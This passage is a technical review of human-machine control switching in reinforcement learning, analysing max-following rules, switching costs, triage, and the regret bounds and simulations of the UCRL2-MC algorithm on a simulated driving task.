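An agent's strengths also don't help if the team never gets to use them. A human's skill on ice, for example, makes no difference on a route without any. Now suppose the human handles a narrow short cut well, but the machine always avoids it. Records of the machine driving alone then contain no situation in which the human's skill on the short cut would have helped. Switching can still help if a handover before the turning leads to the short cut, and if taking it reduces the total cost by more than the handover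 adds. The condition above covers this case because it includes everything that follows a handover from a state that b does reach.

Finally, the gain may be smaller than the cost of switching, as in the traffic example once a switch costs 3 or more.

### Combining agents when switching is free

Calculating S_t(s) requires Q_t, which means solving most of the switching problem first. Finding out how each agent would do alone is easier. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) examines how much a learner can gain from that information when it has several imperfect policies to learn from. It studies two rules, with no penalty for switching.

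At each step, *max-following* finds the agent that would do best from the current state to the end and lets that agent act. *Max-aggregation* instead scores each action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the next state under whichever agent would do best from there, then takes the action with the highest score. It may take an action that none of the agents would have taken, so it is not always a switching policy in the sense used here.

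Cheng and his co-authors proved that both rules do at least as well as every agent, in every state. For max-following, the proof is a short backward induction. Let m_t(s) be the lowest of the agents' costs V^d_t(s), and suppose that from step t + 1 on, max-following costs no more than m_{t+1}. At step t, it follows the agent d whose cost is m_t(s). This step costs the same as if d were in control alone, and the remaining steps cost at most m_{t+1} on average, which is never more than d's own cost-to-go, so the total is at most m_t(s). The claim holds after the last step, when the remaining cost is zero, so it holds at every earlier step too.

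The theorem does not promise a strict improvement. If one agent has the best value in every state, max-following copies that agent. In the two-step drive above, it would leave the machine in control at a cost of 1, while max-aggregation would take the human's action first and the machine's second, at a cost of 0. But max-aggregation can also do worse than max-following, as Cheng and colleagues show with an example in their appendix. Max-aggregation compares two next states worth 0.7 and 0.75 and picks the second, where it eventually earns 0.75. Max-following picks the first and reaches the best outcome available. With the rewards rearranged, max-aggregation does better. Cheng and colleagues explain that both rules value a future state as if a single agent would finish the task from there, although both will choose again at the next step. Backward induction avoids this error because v_{t+1}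 already accounts for all later switches.

Another example in the paper has two agents, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Each earns 1/2 alone. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1, the best possible. If we evaluated each agent only on whole runs, they would look equally poor, and we could not tell that they are optimal together. If each switch costs c and choosing who starts costs nothing, the agents earn 1/2 with no switches, 3/4 − c with one and 1 − 2c with two. Two switches are therefore best if c is below 1/4, and no switches are best if c is above 1/4.

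Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, studied agents whose values must be estimated, also without switching costs. They define an approximate max-following policy as one that always follows an agent whose value is within a margin β of the best. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an episode of L steps, they prove that if β is on the order of ε/L, even the worst such policy earns at most a constant multiple of ε less than the best single agent. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, estimates every agent's value at the first step and chooses whom to follow there. It then runs that choice to see which states come next, and repeats the process step by step. They prove that the resulting policy earns at most a multiple of ε less than the worst approximate max-following policy, and therefore at most a multiple of ε less than the best single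 agent.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for exact values, because it holds on average over starting states and allows a small loss. It also requires very accurate estimates, with a mean squared error of the order of ε³/(|D|L⁴), where |D| is the number of agents and L is the episode length. Doubling the episode length therefore requires an error 16 times smaller.

How much a team gains beyond the best agent varies widely, as Hussing and colleagues show with small constructed problems. In one, three positions lie in a row and every move between neighbours earns 1. An agent that only moves right, or only moves left, earns at most 2 before it gets stuck at the end. Max-following turns around at each end and earns 1 at every step, however long the episode. In another problem, a large reward can be reached only if two agents act in turn. Max-following misses that reward and takes a tiny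 one that a single agent can collect immediately.

A third problem shows that the guarantee can hold even when the gain from switching between agents is lost. From the starting state, either agent alone would earn almost nothing, while max-following earns nearly 1 per step. A small error in the estimates leads to the wrong first choice, which reduces the total to 0. This doesn't violate the theorem, because 0 is close to what the best single agent would have earned.

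In further tests on simulated robot arms, a simplified version of MaxIteration combined two policies trained for other tasks, such as putting a box in a bin and pushing a plate, to perform a new one, such as pushing the box. The combination always did at least as well as the better of the two, and in some cases it completed a task that neither policy could complete alone. In others it earned more reward but still failed. All the agents were software, and there was no penalty for switching between them.

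### What a switching cost changes

These guarantees can fail when switching has a cost. Suppose that on a ten-step drive, the machine costs 0 at odd steps and 0.1 at even steps, while the human costs 0.1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps. The machine starts in control, each switch costs 1, and the agents' actions don't affect later steps.

| Rule | Switches | Driving cost | Switching cost | Total |
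|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always pick the cheaper agent of the moment | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Max-following, ties go to the machine | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Max-following, ties go to whoever has control | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |

Looking one step ahead also leads to choosing the agent with the lower immediate cost here, because the choice does not affect what happens next. If switching were free, this rule would lower the cost from 0.5 to 0. When each switch adds a cost of 1, the rule's cost is 18 times that of never switching.

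Max-following compares each agent's cost to the end of the drive. At odd steps these costs are equal, and the definition used by Hussing and colleagues allows either agent to be chosen in a tie. At step 2, the human's cost to the end is 0.4 and the machine's is 0.5, so every version of the rule must have the human in control by then. The rule therefore incurs the cost of at least one switch, and its total cost stays above 0.5 however it breaks ties.

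How a policy breaks ties matters even where switching is worthwhile. On the row of three positions, both agents have the same value in the middle. Suppose a run lasts ten steps and starts at the left end with the agent that goes right in control, and each switch subtracts 1 from the reward. A max-following policy that keeps the current agent in the middle switches four times and earns 10 − 4 = 6. One that also switches every time it reaches the middle makes nine switches and earns 1, less than the 2 that a single agent would earn.

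The proof above fails at the step from t to t + 1 because it assumes that the team can have the lowest cost-to-go, m_{t+1}, whoever is in control, but getting it may require a switch. As with backward induction, the solution is to include the previous controller d⁻ in the state. Giving control to d and leaving it there then costs c_x(d, d⁻) + V^d_t(s). A rule that always picks the agent with the lowest sum is max-following in the enlarged problem, so the theorem applies and the rule is never worse than either agent alone. In the ten-step drive, the rule keeps the machine in control throughout. In the traffic example, it finds the best policy at both c_x = 1 and c_x = 2.

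The rule doesn't always find the best policy, because it evaluates each handover as if it were the last. Suppose that over ten steps, the machine's cost is 5 at step 2 and 0 otherwise, while the human's cost is 0 at step 2 but 3 at every other step. With c_x = 1, switching to the human for step 2 and then back to the machine gives a total cost of 2. The rule instead compares 5 for keeping the machine in control with 1 + 8 × 3 = 25 for giving the human control from step 2 to the end, so it never hands over and the total cost is 5.

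### A single decision

Switching is much simpler when one case doesn't affect the next. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) studies triage, in which a program predicts some cases and passes the rest to human experts. It proves that, for a program trained to work alone, passing on some cases lowers the average error whenever the humans' expected error is lower than the program's on a group of cases that occurs with positive probability. This is the condition for strict improvement above when the cost of switching is zero and the probability of reaching a case doesn't depend on who handled the one before.

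They also prove that, for any fixed program, the best rule passes a case to the human when the program's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. With no limit on human work, the threshold is 0. If humans can take at most a share b of the cases, the threshold rises until the rule respects that limit. It then acts like the control cost c_c, as a penalty on each use of the human.

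The human's expected error has to include how much experts disagree. Okati and colleagues show that computing it from the experts' average prediction gives a biased result when errors are squared. If two experts guess 4 and 6 and the truth is 5, their average is exactly right, but whichever expert gets the case will be off by 1.

In a small synthetic test with 72 points, the program's average squared error was 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 with the best triage between it and simulated humans. The humans' error varied by region and averaged about 0.0038, based on the noise levels set for the test, so the combination did better than either alone. The measured errors come from the same points used to fit the program, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

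The ten-step drive shows that the switching cost alone can make the threshold rule fail on a sequence of steps. Nobody's action affects the next step there either, so each step looks like a separate case. But a threshold of 0 on the difference in errors gives control to whichever agent has the lower error at each step, which produces the total of 9.

### Beating the better agent while learning

All of this compares the better agent with the best policy, which a carmaker can calculate only if it knows how both agents drive. If it has to learn, it pays for its early mistakes. The *regret* after K episodes, R, is the expected cost of the policies used so far minus what the best switching policy would have cost over the same episodes. The learner has then paid K times the best policy's cost plus R, while the better agent would have paid K times its own cost. The learner is ahead in total only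 if

R / K < gap

where the gap is the difference per episode between the better agent and the best policy.

For the learning methods discussed later, regret R grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes K. If R is at most C√K for some constant C, the average regret per episode is at most C/√K, which falls below the gap after about (C/gap)² episodes. In the traffic example, the gap is 0.536 at c_x = 1 and 0.20 at c_x = 2, so for the same C, the second case takes (0.536/0.20)² ≈ 7.2 times as many episodes. With C = 10, chosen only for illustration, that is about 350 drives at c_x = 1 and 2,500 at c_x = 2. These are upper limits, so a learner may get ahead sooner.

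The learner starts to beat the better agent on individual drives before it does so in total. If regret grows exactly as C√K, the Kth drive adds about C/(2√K), which falls below the gap after a quarter of the drives needed for the total to break even. Until then the learner falls further behind, by up to C²/(4 · gap). With C = 10, this maximum is about 47 at c_x = 1, equal to the total cost of 30 complete drives by the machine alone, and 125 at c_x = 2. A smaller gap therefore means a longer wait and a larger loss.

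In the simulations of Balazadeh and colleagues, the regret of the human alone and of the machine alone grew linearly over 20,000 episodes, while the learned policy's regret grew more and more slowly. An agent with a fixed policy falls short of the best switching policy by the same expected amount in every episode, so its regret is linear by definition, though they attribute the linear growth to a lack of exploration. The slope is the size of that shortfall. Both slopes were positive, so the best switching policy in these simulations was strictly better than either agent alone.

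If the gap is zero, the learner's total cost never falls below that of the better agent. Learning can still be worthwhile, because the carmaker may not know which agent is better. In the traffic example with c_x = 1, the cost per drive would be 3.04 higher if the human always drove than if the machine did.

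## How can switching be learned when neither agent's behaviour is known?

In February 2020, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues treated only the human's policy as unknown. They assumed the machine's policy was known, and they could calculate the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) exactly because they had chosen the probabilities of road, grass, stones and cars on their simulated roads. These transition probabilities can't be calculated this way for a real road, and the carmaker may not know how its own software behaves in traffic it was not trained on. The full method, which followed in July 2022, works for a team of any size and learns both the agents' policies and the environment's transition probabilities from the drives.

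Balazadeh and colleagues call the 2022 algorithm UCRL2-MC, short for "UCRL2 with Multiple Confidence sets". UCRL2 is a general-purpose learning algorithm from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Before each episode, UCRL2-MC fixes a switching policy using the records of all earlier episodes. The team then drives with that policy, and the algorithm uses the new records when it computes the next one.

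### Why each agent has to be tried

Suppose the car is in the middle lane in heavy traffic. The road to the left is clear (cost 0), there is grass straight ahead (2) and there is another car to the right (10). The carmaker knows that the machine's average cost in this state is 2. Human control adds a cost of 0.4. A good driver steers left, straight and right with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so her average total cost is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.2, but the carmaker doesn't know this. The example ignores later steps and the cost of switching.

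A *greedy* method treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and picks the agent with the lower estimated cost. When there are no observations, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues give every action the same probability, here 1/3, which puts the human's estimated cost at 4 + 0.4 = 4.4. The greedy method therefore leaves the machine in control, so the human never drives in this state and the estimate stays at 4.4.

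Forcing a few trials at the start only partly helps. In three trial steps, a driver this good has about a 15% chance of looking worse than the machine, usually because of one collision. The greedy method then never lets her drive there again, and every later visit costs 0.8 more than it should. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues found that a greedy method's regret grew linearly on their simulated roads, which they attributed to a lack of exploration.

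Trying the human can also raise the total cost. A weak driver with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a total cost of 0.6 + 2 + 0.4 = 3, so each step she drives in this state costs 1 more than leaving the machine in control. The carmaker can't tell the two drivers apart without letting them drive, so it faces a trade-off between *exploration*, which gathers information, and *exploitation*, which uses the best option known so far.

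### From counts to frequencies

UCRL2-MC keeps two sets of counts. The first concerns the agents. N(s, d) is the number of past steps on which agent d had control in state s, and N(s, d, a) is the number of those steps on which d took action a. The second set concerns the environment. N′(s, a) is the number of times anyone took action a in state s, and N′(s, a, s′) is how often state s′ came next. Dividing gives the observed frequencies:

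p̂_d(a|s) = N(s, d, a) / N(s, d)

p̂(s′|s, a) = N′(s, a, s′) / N′(s, a)

If the weak driver has had control 100 times in the state above and steered left 50 times, straight 30 times and right 20 times, her observed frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of those steps also adds to the environment counts of how the road continues after each action, and so does each step the machine takes.

### How far the truth may lie from the frequencies

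A hundred observations leave some doubt about the true probabilities. UCRL2-MC therefore surrounds each set of frequencies with a *confidence set*, which contains every probability distribution within a certain distance of them. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 2, for distributions that have no outcome in common. For an agent's policy, the largest distance allowed, or *radius*, is

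β(s, d) = √( 2 · log( t⁷ · |S| · |D| · 2^(|A|+1) / δ ) / max{1, N(s, d)} )

Here log is the natural logarithm, t is the number of steps in all earlier episodes, and |S|, |D| and |A| are the numbers of states, agents and actions. The designer chooses δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

The radius comes from a standard inequality for observed frequencies. After n observations of something with m possible outcomes, the probability that the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by ε or more is at most 2^m · exp(−nε²/2). The radius is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it.

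The terms inside the logarithm are needed because many statements must hold at once. The factor |S| · |D| covers every combination of state and agent. One factor of t covers the possible numbers of visits, since how often an agent will act in a state is not fixed in advance. The remaining t⁶ makes failure less likely as data accumulate. Substituting the radius into the inequality and summing over these cases bounds the failure probability at time t by δ/(2t⁶).

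This makes the radius very cautious. The simulated drives have 3 × 5⁴ = 1,875 states (possible descriptions of the road), 3 actions and 2 agents. After 100,000 steps, with δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the radius is ln(1.2 × 10⁴¹) ≈ 94.6. The radius is √(189.2/100) ≈ 1.38 after 100 visits and 0.14 after 10,000. It exceeds 2 until the 48th visit, so until then the confidence set contains every possible policy. If the 100,000 steps were spread evenly, each agent would have had control only about 27 times in each state, and no set would exclude any policy. In practice, common states get far more visits than rare ones.

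For comparison, the weak driver's frequencies would typically be off by about 0.11 after 100 visits. For 95% confidence about one driver in one state after exactly 100 visits, the same inequality would give a radius of 0.32. Most of the difference comes from t⁷, which contributes 80.6 of the 94.6. The choice of δ hardly matters, because lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases the radius by only about 2%.

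The 2020 algorithm was even more cautious. With the same numbers, its formula gives a radius of 3.04 after 100 visits and excludes nothing until the 232nd visit.

The environment's radius has the same form, with |A| in place of |D|, N′(s, a) in place of N(s, d) and 2^(|S|+1) in place of 2^(|A|+1). The last change makes the radius much larger, because an agent chooses among 3 actions while the formula allows for 1,875 possible next states. With the same numbers, the environment's confidence sets exclude nothing until the 697th visit to a state-action pair.

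Most of those next states are impossible. The car's next cell is already visible, so only the traffic level and the three cells beyond can vary, which leaves at most 3 × 4³ = 192 possibilities. With 192 in the formula, the confidence set would start to exclude something after about 113 visits. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes UCRL2 because its confidence sets need an upper limit on the number of possible outcomes, and calls the performance that results from its wide intervals unacceptable in practice. The paper proposes tighter bounds, with a separate interval for each transition probability, which don't require knowing which outcomes are possible. The criticism also applies to UCRL2-MC, which uses the same kind of set as UCRL2.

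### Planning with the most favourable plausible model

The confidence sets contain many models of the agents and the road that fit the data. UCRL2-MC plans as if the most favourable of them were true, a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It therefore assumes that an agent that has had little chance to show its skill is as good as the data allow, and gives it control. This is the right choice if the agent is that good. Otherwise, each attempt shrinks the agent's confidence set until the estimate matches its actual skill.

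The calculation is the backward induction used for known agents, with two further minimisations:

v_t(s, d⁻) = min_d { c_c(d) + c_x(d, d⁻) + min_{p_d} Σ_a p_d(a|s) · [ c_e(s, a) + min_p Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) · v_{t+1}(s′, d) ] }

The inner optimisation picks the most favourable plausible response of the road to each action, and the outer one then picks the most favourable plausible policy for the agent. Because v_{t+1} depends on who is driving, the chosen response to the same action can differ between the human and the machine. The real road's response does not depend on the driver, so allowing this difference can only make the plan more optimistic.

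Neither minimisation requires a search. The algorithm sorts the outcomes from cheapest to dearest, adds half the radius to the probability of the cheapest, and takes the same amount away from the dearest. It moves only half because each shift changes two probabilities, and both changes count towards the distance. For the weak driver's frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a radius of 0.2 allows a shift of 0.1:

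| | Left (0) | Straight (2) | Right (10) | Average environment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Most favourable, radius 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Most favourable, radius 1.38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the dearest outcome has too little probability to give up, the algorithm takes the rest from the next dearest. (Anyone implementing this should follow the pseudocode in the appendix of the 2022 paper. The formula in its lemma sets the last probability to 0 in this example, which leaves a total of 0.9.)

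After 100 visits, UCRL2-MC plans as if the weak driver always steered onto clear road, although one in five of her past choices hit another car. She appears to cost 0.4, including her control cost, against the machine's 2. Her apparent cost doesn't reach the machine's until the radius falls to 0.2, when it is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. With 100,000 past steps in the formula, that takes about 4,730 visits, each costing 1 more than the machine would. UCRL2-MC would leave the good driver in control throughout, whereas a greedy method that shut her out would lose 0.8 on every visit. After about 5,900 visits, that loss would exceed the 4,730 lost in testing the weak driver. So much testing makes sense only for states that come up very often and where the driver's mistakes do no lasting harm.

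The control and switching costs affect which agent the algorithm tries first. While the confidence sets still include every possible behaviour, every agent seems capable of perfect driving, so the algorithm chooses the one with the lowest cost. If the human has a control cost and the machine has none, a drive that starts with the machine in control stays with the machine. The algorithm tries the human in a given state only once the machine has performed badly enough there to outweigh the cost of involving her, which slows learning about the human. In the 2020 simulations of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, penalties on human control and switching delayed the algorithm's visible advantage over the greedy method until after 2,000 episodes.

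### Running the policy

The recursion yields one switching policy, which UCRL2-MC uses unchanged throughout the next episode. At each step, it gives control to the agent the policy specifies for the current state and previous agent, then records the action and the next state. These data come from the real agents driving on the real road, even though the plan may be optimistic. After the last step, the algorithm updates its counts, frequencies and confidence sets, then plans again.

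Optimism also limits the regret from a mistaken plan. As long as the true probabilities lie within the confidence sets, the plan's predicted cost is no higher than the true cost of the best switching policy. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the true expected cost of the policy used minus its predicted cost. That difference shrinks as the radii do, and Balazadeh and colleagues use this to prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.

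UCRL2-MC replans before every drive. With 10 steps, 1,875 states, 3 actions and 2 agents, this means solving the inner minimisation 112,500 times, each time over 1,875 possible next states. The original UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues designed for a process that never restarts, replans less often. It keeps a policy until it reaches a state where the policy's chosen action has been taken twice as many times as when that policy began. It also has to estimate the rewards, while UCRL2-MC takes the costs as given.

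### Learning the agents and the environment separately

A carmaker could also apply UCRL2 directly to the ordinary model of switching, in which the action is the choice of agent. On the icy bend described earlier, it would then learn only how often the first driver skids, whereas UCRL2-MC would learn what happens when a car brakes or coasts on the ice, which also helps with the next driver.

The sizes of the tables show what is at stake. These are the numbers of probabilities to estimate in the simulated driving task, counting impossible transitions too:

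| | UCRL2 | UCRL2-MC |
|---|---|---|
| First human and the machine | 7,031,250 | 10,558,125 |
| Each further human | 3,515,625 | 5,625 |

For the first team, UCRL2-MC has more table entries to learn than UCRL2, because there are three actions but only two agents. With a second driver the totals are almost equal, and with three or more UCRL2-MC has fewer. Balazadeh and colleagues likewise obtain a weaker regret bound than UCRL2's for a single team and a better one for many teams that share the environment's confidence sets. The number of entries is only a rough guide to how many drives are needed, since many entries concern states that hardly ever occur.

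Sharing works only if the next driver's roads respond in the same way as those of earlier drivers. If the first thousand customers live in a dry city and the next one lives in the mountains, the shared confidence sets will have narrowed around probabilities that are wrong for the new driver. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies such changes in environment, but for a learned policy that hands over once to an expert, who then finishes the task.

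Other models of human-machine teams have a structure that a learning algorithm can use in a similar way. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) study a machine that can only advise a person or stay silent. The person follows each piece of advice with some unknown probability. If the machine knows everything else, the algorithm can be optimistic simply by planning with the highest plausible probability, because a higher probability never lowers the best result the team can reach. For episodes of H steps, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of episodes with clearly inferior advice grows at most with H², compared with H³ for a comparable general-purpose method. They attribute this improvement to the structure of the problem rather than to a smaller number of unknowns.

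When the environment and the person's own policy are also unknown, Chen and colleagues' algorithm first explores for a set number of episodes. It can then calculate near-optimal advice for any penalty on giving it. UCRL2-MC has no separate exploration phase. A designer who later raises the cost of human control can keep its counts, because they don't depend on the costs. But the algorithm gathered them while planning for the old costs, so it may have few observations of the states that matter under the new ones.

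### What the algorithm takes for granted

UCRL2-MC needs a finite list of states and actions because it keeps a separate count for each combination. Someone has to decide, for instance, when a slight turn of the wheel counts as "left". The algorithm also needs all three cost functions beforehand, because it can estimate how often a driver ends up on the grass but not how bad that is.

UCRL2-MC has to observe the state, which agent had control and which action that agent took. It could not keep its separate counts in the grid maze of Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, where the manager never observes the individual actions.

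The strongest assumption is that each agent chooses its action by fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The confidence sets allow these probabilities to vary between steps of an episode, but the algorithm pools its counts across all steps, so it can't learn such variation. If a driver steers worse after an hour at the wheel, the observed frequencies would converge to an average of fresh and tired driving. Balazadeh and colleagues note that redefining the state can sometimes fix this, but the algorithm would start with no data on each new state.

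## What do the regret bounds guarantee, and do simulations agree?

Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the total regret of UCRL2-MC grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per drive therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner does as well on average as if it had known both drivers and the road from the start. The proof gives little idea of how long that takes. For the simulated drives, the bound is thousands of times larger than the highest possible regret, yet the learner improved within a few thousand drives.

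### What the theorem states

The theorem assumes that the environment, control and switching costs of a single step add up to less than 1. In the simulated drives a step can cost up to 10 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 10.3, so applying the theorem to them means dividing all costs by slightly more than that. After K drives of L steps each (T = KL steps in total), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

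R(T) ≤ 13 · L · √( |A||S||D| · T · log(|S||D|T/δ) ) + 12 · L|S| · √( |A| · T · log(|S||A|T/δ) )

The theorem itself (Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper) leaves the two constants open, and the values 13 and 12 come from its proof.

The first term bounds the regret from not knowing the agents, and the second bounds the regret from not knowing the environment. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first is √(|D|/|S|) times the second. With 1,875 states and 2 agents, that ratio is about 3%, so nearly all of the bound comes from not knowing the environment.

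Quadrupling the number of drives doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per drive halves. The bound grows faster with the length of each drive. Doubling the steps per drive while keeping the number of drives fixed raises it by a factor of about 2.8, because L appears both in front of the square root and inside T. Doubling the number of states almost doubles the bound.

The theorem covers every team and every road that fit the assumptions, including the hardest ones. It limits only the total regret over all drives, so a single drive can still have high regret, even late in learning.

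### How uncertainty turns into regret

Because the algorithm plans optimistically, the regret of a drive is at most the amount by which the plan underestimated its expected cost, as long as the confidence sets contain the true distributions. At each step, the plan can be wrong about the probabilities of the agent's action and of the environment's response. The cost of the rest of the drive lies between 0 and L, so using the wrong distribution shifts the expected cost by at most L times half the distance between the assumed distribution and the true one. Both lie within one radius of the observed frequencies, so they are at most two radii apart, and the shift is at most L times the radius. Each step therefore adds at most L times the sum of the agent's and environment's radii to the underestimate.

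The remaining step is to add up the radii over all visits. After n visits, a radius is proportional to 1/√n, so over 100 visits to the same combination of state and agent, the radii add up to a constant times 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 18.6. For n visits, this sum is below 2√n. The total over all combinations is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and with M combinations and T steps it is at most 2√(MT). For the agents, M is |S||D|, because each agent may behave differently in each state. For the environment, M is |S||A|.

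The radius also grows with the square root of the number of possible outcomes, which is |A| for an agent's choice and |S| for the road's response. Multiplying these factors by L gives the two terms:

L · √|A| · √(|S||D|T) = L√(|A||S||D|T)

L · √|S| · √(|S||A|T) = L|S|√(|A|T)

UCRL2-MC updates its counts only between drives, so a state visited several times in one drive keeps the same confidence radius throughout. This adds a constant factor to the regret bound, along with a term that doesn't grow with K. The confidence sets may also fail to contain the true values. In the first few drives, such failures add at most √T to the regret, and the proof shows that later failures are very unlikely.

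### One team and many teams

Balazadeh and colleagues give the regret bound of UCRL2 as a constant times L|S|√(|D|T), ignoring logarithms. The main term of the UCRL2-MC bound has the number of actions in place of |D|, the number of agents, so UCRL2 has the better bound for a single team whenever there are no more agents than actions. For the simulated car, with two agents and three actions, the UCRL2-MC bound is about 1.26 times as large as the UCRL2 bound.

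The comparison favors UCRL2 because its bound assumes that the algorithm is given the fact that the agent chosen now becomes the previous agent at the next step. If UCRL2 treated the pair (s, d⁻) as an ordinary state and had to learn this too, the same kind of calculation would double its bound for a team of two, and UCRL2-MC would have the smaller bound even for one team.

For N teams that share the environment's confidence sets and make K drives each, Corollary 3 of the same paper bounds the sum of their regrets by

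ρ₁ · NL√( |A||S||D| · T · log(|S||D|T/δ) ) + ρ₂ · L|S|√( |A| · NT · log(|S||A|T/δ) )

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are constants. The agents' term grows in proportion to N, since each new driver is a stranger. The environment's term grows only with √N, because every drive by any team adds to the same counts. Separate copies of UCRL2 share nothing, so their bound is N times the bound for one team. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for UCRL2-MC divided by the one for UCRL2 is

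√( |A| / (|D|N) ) + √( |A| / |S| )

| Number of teams | Ratio for the simulated car |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| no limit | 0.04 |

Two teams are enough to put UCRL2-MC ahead. These are ratios of upper limits, though, and the actual regrets may compare quite differently.

### The bound at the size of the experiment

The main simulation had 20,000 drives of ten steps each, or 200,000 steps. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no learner's regret can exceed 200,000, so a bound is informative only if it is lower than that. The table uses δ = 0.05.

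| | Agents' term | Environment's term |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem, with the constants from its proof | 30 million | 851 million |
| The proof before its last simplification | 12 million | 51 million |

The theorem's regret bound is about 881 million, roughly 4,400 times the largest regret possible. The bound becomes smaller than the number of steps only after about 6.7 × 10¹² steps, or 670 billion drives.

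Much of the excess comes from replacing the logarithm in the environment's radius with a larger quantity to simplify the bound. The logarithm is about 1,400 here, mostly because the formula allows for 1,875 possible next states, while its replacement is about 313,000. Without that replacement, the total would be 63 million, which is still 315 times too high, and the bound would become informative after about 2.2 billion drives. The agents' term would also be about a quarter of the environment's instead of 3%, so the theorem understates the agents' part of the problem.

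The bound is loose even for a task with few states. RiverSwim, the other simulated task, has six states, two actions and episodes of 20 steps. After 20,000 episodes, the theorem's bound is about 9 million, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 400,000. The bound would become informative after roughly 14 million episodes.

### How much better could a bound be?

*A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives √(H³SAK) as the best achievable order of regret in a general problem with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps. This bound applies when the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. In the ordinary model of switching, the states are the pairs (s, d⁻) and the actions are the agents, so the bound becomes L|D|√(|S|T).

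If we ignore constants and logarithms, the sharper expression for the simulated car is about 39 times smaller than the bound for UCRL2-MC. It then falls below the number of steps after roughly 75,000 drives, while the bound for UCRL2-MC does so after more than 100 million.

For many teams that share nothing, the sharper general bound is NL|D|√(|S|T). With two agents and three actions, the agents' term in UCRL2-MC's bound is already 1.22 times as large, before adding the environment's term. Corollary 3 therefore shows an advantage over UCRL2 but not over the best general methods. A sharper analysis of the two-layer model might show an advantage over those methods too.

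There is a limit to what such an analysis could save. Suppose every drive has one step, switching is free and everybody knows how the road responds. For each starting state, the learner then only has to find out which agent does better. This is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, recall that the worst-case regret for k arms over n rounds is of order √(kn). With |S| equally common starting states, each comes up T/|S| times, so the total is

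|S| · √( |D| · T/|S| ) = √(|S||D|T)

For one-step drives, the agents' term of UCRL2-MC is only √|A| times as large, apart from constants and logarithms. Data from earlier teams can reduce the regret from learning the environment, but however much there is, every new team can still face regret of this order, because the algorithm has to learn how each new driver behaves.

A carmaker that only wants to do as well as the better of the two agents has a much easier problem. It can treat "human all the way" and "machine all the way" as the two arms of a bandit and choose one before each drive. The total cost of a drive is at most L, so the regret against the better agent is of order L√(|D|K), or 10 × √40,000 = 2,000 for the simulated car. That is 1% of the largest regret possible, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. However, this learner never finds a policy that beats both agents.

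### The simulated drives

In the driving simulation, the traffic level determines the mix of cells on the road. On empty roads, 70% of cells are clear road, 20% are grass and 10% are stone. Other cars replace clear road in 10% of all cells in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic. Each drive starts at a random traffic level, which rarely changes from one row to the next. Only the team's own car moves.

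The machine learned its policy on drives that started on empty roads. The simulated human estimates the cost of each cell she can reach, with a random error, and steers for the cell that looks best. Her noise level in the main simulation was 2. If that is the standard deviation of her error, she judges grass to be better than clear road about 24% of the time, but judges another car to be better than clear road only about once in 5,000 comparisons. Her typical mistake is therefore to drive onto grass, which has a low cost. She does this even on empty roads, where the machine is close to perfect.

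Over 20,000 drives, the regrets of UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 flattened out and were similar in size, while the regret of either agent alone grew linearly. Both algorithms' total regrets stayed below 100,000 in the simulation's cost units, compared with the theorem's bound of about 9 billion. The flattening is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't establish that regret grows with the square root of the number of drives rather than at some other rate slower than linear.

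The learned policies also made sense, leaving the machine in control on empty roads and using the human more as traffic increased. Balazadeh and colleagues checked this on 500 sampled roads for each starting traffic level, with and without penalties for human control and switching.

In the sample drives, UCRL2-MC had already learned to prefer the human in heavy traffic after about 3,000 drives, which is hard to explain with the published formulas. One heavy-traffic state has another car straight ahead and a clear road on both sides. A third of all rows have heavy traffic, and in those rows this pattern has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. It would therefore come up about 500 times in the 30,000 steps of those 3,000 drives, even if the car never left the middle lane. Under the theorem's formula, the confidence set for an action in this state excludes nothing until an agent has taken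 that action there about 690 times.

Until then, the plan can be based on the assumption that any action leads to the best possible next state. The simulation penalizes a collision only once the car is in the occupied cell, so steering into the other car would score as well as avoiding it, and the human's better judgement would have no effect on the plan.

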